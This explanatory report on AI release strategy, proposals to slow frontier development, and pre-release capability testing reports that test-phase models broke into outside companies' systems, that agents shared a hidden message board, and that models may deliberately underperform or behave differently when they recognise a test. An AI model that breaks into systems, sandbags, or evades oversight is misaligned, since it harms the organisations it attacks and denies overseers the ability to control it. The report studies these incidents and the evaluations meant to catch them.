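OpenAI had tried a staged release seven years earlier. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full model because of "malicious applications". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the staged release, mentions fake news, emails impersonating other people, and automated abuse on social media.

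The company published progressively larger versions about three months apart. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three largest.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Because the last step added so little credibility, OpenAI became more inclined to publish the full model, which it did on 5 November. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had also learned that misuse was possible, because a research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had further trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

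The main technical defence, software to detect machine-written text, wasn't ready. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would probably have to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. The detector it published in November identified about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose such a detector also classified 95% of human writing correctly, and a website used it on 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 495 posts written by people. OpenAI said that the detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone and that publishing it would help adversaries to avoid detection.

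OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because withholding it no longer achieved much. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, also announced that he had copied the model and intended to publish it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

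GPT-2 shows that a company can carry out a staged release and learn from each step, but it doesn't show that waiting prevented harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay prevented it, that the model was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The first two explanations would justify opposite decisions about the next model, and the evidence from 2019 doesn't show which is correct.

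### Phasing in the loss of jobs

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that a technology that works as intended can still arrive too fast for the people whose work it replaces. Fore (2026), in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*, reports his example of about two million US truck drivers, some of whom earn well over $100,000 a year. Dimon warned that replacing them all at once with driverless trucks could lead to civil unrest. "Phase it in. Retrain," he said, and he would accept government limits on mass layoffs if they were necessary "to save society". In February he acknowledged that driverless trucks would save lives and fuel, but still thought the harm to society from eliminating the jobs all at once would outweigh those benefits (Fortune, 2026).

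The speed of job losses matters even if the total is the same. If drivers' careers last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 50,000 of the two million retire each year. Retirement alone would account for a quarter of the lost jobs if the losses were spread over ten years, but only a fortieth if they all came in one. The slower pace would also give young people time to choose other work. Bernardi and colleagues add that a shock to the labour market may be harder to repair later than to soften early, because mass discontent can destabilise the institutions that would have to respond.

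But Dimon wanted to control how quickly employers use AI to replace people, not to make AI companies hold back their models. "You're not going to slow it down," he said of AI. Delaying Astra by three months would do little for a lorry driver, whose job depends on when hauliers buy driverless vehicles and when regulators allow them on the road. A law on layoffs would help more directly. Phasing in AI also requires a retraining scheme that works, and Dimon called the US programme for workers who lost their jobs to offshoring "incredibly poorly done". The argument is mostly precautionary so far. Fore cites a count by the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of just 55,000 job cuts caused by AI in 2025.

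### Unequal access, secrecy and the missing end date

Staged access gives an advantage to the organisations that get in first, which are often large. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists partners such as Accenture, IBM, PwC, Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. A volunteer who maintains important free software may need the model more than a consultancy does, but can't pay as much.

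OpenAI replies that partners can build its models into products and services for their own customers, and that it subsidises others directly. According to its *Daybreak* page, it has offered defenders $1 billion in credits. Nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software and operators of critical infrastructure can apply, though OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying doesn't guarantee money or access. Opening the full model to everyone would give it to attackers on the same day, and it wouldn't remove the inequality either, because a small hospital would still lack the staff to use it.

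Some security researchers have a more serious complaint. According to The Vanguard USA, they told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This dispute depends more on how far those models are behind Astra than on any general principle about openness. If the gap is large, OpenAI's restrictions protect everyone while defenders catch up, but if it is small, they mainly hinder honest people.

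Restricted access may also favour the developer's own country. The US government was among Astra's first testers, and it carries out cyberattacks as well as defending against them. A foreign power company might reasonably worry that US agencies had learned about a flaw in its equipment before it did. Some Daybreak partners are based outside the US, including Capgemini in France and NCC Group and Sophos in Britain, but they aren't necessarily among the alpha testers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes test frontier models together before release and share what they find, which would give other countries a warning even if they didn't get the full model.

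Secrecy makes a company's claims hard to check. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported a largely negative reaction from academic researchers, some of whom said the model was nothing special. Packt Hub quoted critics including the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar, who accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its results. OpenAI partly answered this by letting four research organisations study the unreleased full model under a legal agreement. It could do something similar for models like Astra. It may have good reason not to name its alpha testers, since attackers might target them, but it could say how many there are and which countries and industries they come from.

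"Until defences are ready" is the hardest condition to define, because some hospital will always be running old software and a company could cite unreadiness forever. Toner's argument puts an outer limit on the delay, because once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere, withholding it only deprives defenders. But nobody knows that date in advance, and a company needs some rule before then. OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 was better in this respect than its plan for Astra. In August 2019 it said it expected to release the full model within a few months, unless research by its partners or misuse of the smaller version changed its mind. Under a comparable rule for a hacking model, a company might open the advanced functions to all vetted defenders after 90 days, unless the maintainers of critical software showed they needed longer to repair specific flaws.

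## The case for slowing development as well as release

Some researchers and executives think that delaying a model's release comes too late, and that companies also need to slow the work that produces new models. If OpenAI had promised to open Astra's hacking functions to all vetted defenders after 90 days, the promise would have covered only outsiders' use of the model, and OpenAI's staff could have spent those 90 days using Astra to build something more capable. The case for slowing development gained support in the summer of 2026, when models that companies were still testing reached real systems outside the companies.

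### Break-ins during testing

Four companies disclosed such incidents within about two months, according to a chronology by KTVU.

| Company | Date of disclosure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Claude broke into three organisations, which Anthropic declined to name |
| Meta | 5 August | Muse broke into another company |
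| Google | 18 September | Gemini had broken into three companies in May |

Others sometimes noticed these incidents before the developers did, and the developers were sometimes slow to disclose them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Google disclosed its three cases four months after they happened, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post from August, says that OpenAI had for months been training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and found this out only after the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had also tried to hack a Canadian government website. It saw similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but wasn't confident that these agents were OpenAI's.

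These incidents are better evidence for safer testing than for slower training. Meta, for example, blamed an outside firm for setting up the test incorrectly, and a company can fix that kind of mistake without delaying its next model. The break-ins support a slowdown only if models are becoming more dangerous faster than companies are learning to contain them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage because they weren't capable enough to do more. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with the same disregard for instructions could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's judgement about systems nobody has built yet, but he applied it to his own company as well as to OpenAI,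 writing that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had been its own.

### AI that helps to build AI

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model, and each new model doubles the speed of work on the next. The second model takes six months and the third takes three. Safety staff who needed four months to study each model would finish with the first before the second arrived, but they would still be studying the second when the third arrived.

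There is evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress, though nobody has shown that progress doubles with every generation. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that around 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, reports these figures and points out two limits. First, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the developer found that some new versions of Claude had become worse at his own, messier work. Second, most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone.

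AI already helps to develop new AI models, but people are still part of the process. Amodei distinguishes the ordinary use of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He says that no model can do this yet but that one may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

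### The employees' letter of July 2026

Many of the people who build these models had already asked for the means to slow down. In late July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed it, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief.

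The letter was more cautious than its title suggests. It asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. Someone could sign it while believing that companies should continue at full speed for now, as long as governments had a working way to slow them down. It therefore shows that many insiders wanted the option of slowing down, but not that they agreed on when to use it.

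### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, who could verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

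Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time over each one to make it safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) described a scheme in which AI developers would agree in advance when to halt development. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work. All of them would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

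Amodei thinks a general slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. The models of that period couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Opponents of a pause made much the same point. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory and toy experiments, much of which led nowhere.

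That objection is weaker now that researchers have capable models to examine. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But if more capable models fail in new ways, researchers will eventually learn all they can from the current ones, and more time won't help much until somebody builds the next model.

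### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release.
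3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to observe a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it used a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period.
5. The government would slow the frontier itself, for instance by blocking models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

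The first three principles would subject internal models to the kind of scrutiny that people usually associate with release. The last two would directly limit how fast companies can progress.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. Under a 60-day waiting period, its researchers couldn't use that model to improve future ones until 30 April, and would have to keep using the previous model. If the company produced a new model every four months, its best model would be unavailable for this research about half the time. Development would continue, but more slowly than if researchers could use each model as soon as it was ready.

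A waiting period could also reverse the usual order, in which companies use a model internally before releasing it. In August the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer one, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. It pointed out that the public would then probably get a model before the developer's own researchers could use it to build the next one, and it thought this would help society respond. Slowing development this way needn't delay release, and it would reduce the gap between what companies have and what outsiders have seen.

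Amodei considered two methods for the fifth principle. The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or it could block models at capability thresholds until safeguards caught up. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he is open to both but prefers thresholds because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. Under thresholds, a company with better safeguards could move faster, whereas a limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally.

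### What Anthropic changed in November

Amodei also described measures Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. These concern different models and different stages of development, although some news reports treated them as a single six-week delay to a new model.

The delay of at least six weeks applies to the next model's pretraining, which is now due to start in January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

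When Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, it will now wait 14 days before its researchers can use that model to make later ones more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. This waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. He calls it an experiment and says it may get longer.

Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers are good enough for them. This pause is unrelated to the January date. The company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson quotes Amodei on both decisions, but describes the six weeks as time gained by holding back the model's release. Nolan (2026) similarly describes a delay to training under the title *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

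Anthropic is using the time partly to protect its models from theft and partly to improve how they behave. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company now assesses major new algorithms before using them in training, both for safety and for how easily people can monitor the resulting model. Anthropic can do all of this without waiting for hospitals or water companies to adapt.

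### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long each measure would delay two milestones. The first is an AI system as good at AI research as the best people, which would let companies fully automate that research. The second is a system that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026) reported the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* the day after Amodei's essay appeared.

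A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

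Each of these figures is the median of a wide range of possible results from a computer model. For the longer waiting period, Lifland also assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

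The estimated effect of postponing the pretraining run is small because Anthropic's other research will continue. By January its staff may have found better training methods, so the delayed run could produce a better model. A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the loop each time a new model arrives. If moving more than 100 people to safety work also slows Anthropic's research, the measures together could have a larger effect than the estimate for the postponed run.

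Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as the Associated Press reported. He and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay might erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while barely changing when the world first has to deal with a dangerous capability. But in his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. On these estimates, even his proposed law would fall well short of that unless the agency lengthened the waiting period or the fifth principle added much more.

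### The case for a pause and an international agreement

The AI Futures Project sees this shortfall as a reason to stop. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. The United States can't slow down for that long by itself, because it doesn't lead China by many years. He wants the country to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

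In August, the group had worked out ways to enforce a slowdown within the United States. In the simplest, the government would order companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Companies would keep earning money but have no computing power left to train new models. In a looser version, they would use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish nearly all of the safety research, so a company that tried to pass off other work as safety research would be funding results its competitors could use.

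The AI Futures Project also considered a limit on risk itself, under which outside assessors would check that each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe stayed below, for example, 1% per month. The group admits that this is enormously high. Three companies at that level would together reach about 40% in 17 months. Although only an example, the figure shows how much danger the group thinks even a regulated race might involve.

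In August the AI Futures Project thought that a well-run system of risk assessment would be best in principle, because companies would slow down only where that made them safer. Its members now oppose relying on such a system for now, and so disagree with Amodei, who prefers thresholds. Risk assessments need expert judgement, and companies would put pressure on the assessors, whereas an auditor can count how much computing power a company uses. But most of the delay from a fixed limit on computing power comes early, while the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable later, when models are more capable and mistakes more dangerous.

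Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. If China joined an agreement that both sides could verify, that would remove only the first objection. To accept a joint pause, Amodei would also have to believe that the benefits could wait, or that his confidence in building AI safely was premature. But he says that Anthropic would stop if it ever decided that safe development was impossible.

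Some people outside the companies want to go further than his five principles. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### Rivals abroad

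Opponents of a slowdown fear that China would catch up. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. His plan does combine cooperation with export controls, so China would be negotiating with a country that was also trying to limit its progress. After the first essay, though, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

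The seriousness of the objection depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. On Lifland's estimates, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the most capable systems by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese companies continued at the same speed, that delay would use up most of a 6-month lead but less than half of a 12-month one.

Slower progress in the United States might also slow Chinese companies, which can train their models on the answers of American ones or steal American methods, because they would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project relies on this to argue that a domestic slowdown has value even without a treaty. The argument is reasonable for a delay of a few months, but over several years China would have more time to develop its own methods, which is why Lifland's preferred plan depends on an agreement.

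### Regulatory capture and commercial motives

A company that asks for regulation may be asking for rules that favor it over its competitors, a problem known as regulatory capture. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, and can easily afford government testing, evaluators and a waiting period. Tech Trenches argues that a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. This objection holds even though the proposed law would spare companies well behind the frontier, because the costs would begin just as a new competitor became a threat.

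Anthropic's lobbying gives this suspicion some support. In October, *Politico* reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have let a federal judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state AI rules. In his November essay, Amodei proposes broader powers to block models and says states should be free to go beyond federal law in most areas. He may have changed his mind after criticism of the draft, but lawmakers will need to see which version the company supports when there is an actual bill.

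The timing also raises doubts. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches admits that some of the rise may have come from funds that had to buy the stock because it was joining a major index. But investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a serious cost. They could also have read about it beforehand, because the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October listed a delay of more than a month to pretraining as a risk to the business.

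The prospectus is also evidence in Anthropic's favor. Even Tech Trenches believes that the company really did postpone something, because a false statement in the prospectus could have legal consequences. Anthropic has apparently made larger sacrifices before. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead as a result.

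Alberto considers Amodei mostly honest, and points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it. A warning can be true even if the executive who gives it profits from it. But outsiders can't yet check Anthropic's account in detail, because they never saw the original November schedule and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. If Anthropic published a record of every project that used a new model in its first two weeks, people who distrust its motives could judge the experiment for themselves.

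## How a model's capabilities are tested before release

Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model that reaches a capability threshold before its safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI already uses thresholds to decide how to release its models. Both approaches require knowing what a model can do, which developers and outside testers measure with capability evaluations. What a model can do may differ from what it tends to do, and from what customers can get from it with its safeguards in place. Companies' methods vary, but they usually start by writing down a harm they fear and finish by publishing a report on the model.

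### Setting a threshold

Nobody can test whether a model is dangerous in general, so testers begin with a particular harm. A company picks a broad danger, such as biological weapons, and works out with specialists how someone might use a model to cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum calls this threat modelling. It affects every later step; if the company is worried about novices, for example, its test questions should sound like a novice's. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests taking such questions from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI. The institute, which has tested frontier models since 2023, also found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a model that does poorly in one area may still be dangerous in another.

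The company then decides how much ability would be too much. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model before release, describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones.

A threshold can be a measurable condition or a description that experts have to interpret. Outsiders can check a measurable condition and will notice if the company later loosens it. Most companies have preferred descriptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe"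 with no method for measuring severity.

Descriptions have an advantage over fixed test scores, which become useless once every new model exceeds them. Anthropic's February 2026 framework put less emphasis on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card. Stelling and colleagues accept that frameworks will change, but point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise unless companies log and justify each change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists such changes, including new versions of the company's thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

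### Choosing the version, the access and the time

A model keeps changing until its developer stops training it, so testers must choose which version to examine. An early test gives the developer more time to build safeguards, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that some tests mean little before the later stages of training. A test of the final version covers the model the developer is about to release, but by then the developer may have announced a release date. The AI Security Institute would ideally test at several points, and again after release if the developer adds a feature such as web search or if outsiders discover better ways to use the model.

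Testers also need to settle whether they will use the model as customers will, with its filters on, or a version without filters or refusals. Testing with the filters on shows what an ordinary user could do with the model. The unfiltered version shows what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting round the safeguards. This is more useful for deciding whether the model has reached a threshold, but it requires the company to trust outsiders with a more dangerous version than the one customers will use.

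In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a written report. If the results suggested a worrying improvement, staff spent another one to two weeks probing the model by hand. The most serious cases called for several weeks of work by specialists, possibly including trials with human participants. This approach lets a small team watch for many dangers at once and suits companies in a hurry to release. But it works only if the automated tests identify every model that needs closer testing, and the institute said it was an open question whether they do.

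### Bringing out a model's full ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, refused, had poor tools, ran out of time or deliberately underperformed. Testers therefore try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings and build software around the model, known as scaffolding, so that it can search the internet, manage files or try again after an error. They may also train it further on similar tasks.

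Refusals are easiest for the developer to deal with, because it can test a "helpful-only" version of the model that has had less safety training. Anthropic did this when it measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version did better than Claude Opus 5 and almost as well as Claude Mythos 5.1. Outside testers without access to such a version have to spend part of their time breaking the safeguards before they can measure anything else.

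Testers can also look for cases where a model failed a task it was able to do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic checked 1,000 of that model's test transcripts for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Such checks are harder if a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

Testers should give a model every advantage if they want to know the worst it could do, since attackers will have months after the release to find better methods. If they want to know how fast models are improving, they need to test them all in the same way, even if that keeps the newest ones from performing at their best.

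According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) on each of its shorter hacking tasks. The institute admits that this limit understates what the models can do, but without it the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't measure the trend. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks.

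Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, they may find a prompt that works only on those tasks. The institute avoids this by refining prompts on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

### From question sets to agent tasks

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. LAB-Bench, for example, measures performance on practical biology research tasks, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers knowledge of virology. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers instantly, but open questions reveal more about what a model understands. Another AI model can mark the open answers using a guide written by experts, as long as people check that its marks agree with their own. Question sets can cover many subjects in a few days, but they measure how well a model answers well-written questions, and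 an attacker may not know what to ask. The AI Security Institute advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

Agent tasks take more work to build because the model has to act. Testers give it tools and a goal, then leave it to work. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, so testers only need to check whether it found the text. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each task tests only a few skills, and a real attack requires many skills in the right order.

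Specialists can also examine a model by hand, which testers call red teaming. They may work through a planned scenario or give the model an open-ended goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. They can follow up on odd behavior that an automated test would miss. But their time is expensive, so they usually try each scenario only once.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. According to the institute, the network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. To do so, it must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar software works. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*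 (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine groups, and the model works through a fairly simple program that lets it use standard hacking tools. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have got further. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in that network's ordinary computer systems, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the equipment.

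OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed The Last Ones as well, in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The institute later put the figure at 3 of 10. It also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A company that tested only the first version of Mythos Preview would have badly underestimated the model it had by the end of training, even though both versions had the same name.

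The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone had given it access. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. A bank with a good security team would be a much harder target, but a hospital supplier that takes months to install security updates may be closer to the simulated network. The weaker targets matter more for deciding how long society needs to prepare.

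The average number of steps also gave defenders a reason to start preparing before any model finished an attack, because it showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. A count of completed attacks alone would have stayed at zero until the first success in April.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift studies measure whether people do better with a model's help, which none of these tests can show. Researchers give some people the model, limit others to what they already had, such as the internet, and compare how the two groups perform. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

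Researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which could have hidden some of the models' capabilities. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

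Participants worked alone in the laboratory for four hours each weekday over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker. Together, these tasks represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some that they didn't need. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

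Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished for this comparison to show much about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Given how few people succeeded, they calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

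The results for individual tasks were a little more favourable to AI. In the group with AI, 68.8% of participants grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached all but one of these steps. They then combined the results in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, which suggested that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62.

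Suppose 20 out of 100 novices could complete a laboratory task with the internet alone. The best estimate is that about 28 would complete it with AI, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. Based on this trial, a huge effect on this kind of task is unlikely, but AI could have helped a fair amount or not at all.

The participants' experiences help explain why models that did so well on biology questions didn't help more. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Some people also didn't make full use of the models. Of those who had AI, 40% never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it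 was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial left out some of the difficulties of a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks without combining the results. But a determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks and learn to use AI better. The estimate of 1.4 also doesn't apply to newer models such as Astra or Opus 5.5, because participants used older ones such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 becoming available partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

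A trial like this is hard to fit in before a release. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after it ended. A company that wanted the same evidence about a finished model might have to hold it back for most of a year. The AI Security Institute sees human trials partly as a way to calibrate cheaper, automated tests. Once researchers know what level of ability gives people dangerous help, they can use those tests to watch for it. This is sensible, but it depends on test scores moving roughly in line with how much the model helps people, and in this trial high scores went with very modest help.

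### Choosing what to compare a model with

Testers can compare a model's results with those of people or of earlier models. Comparing with people gives a better idea of how the model might change the world, but human results are slow and expensive to collect. The AI Security Institute has timed experts on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It uses these times to describe a model's ability, reporting for instance that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the estimates are too long, models will look more capable than they are.

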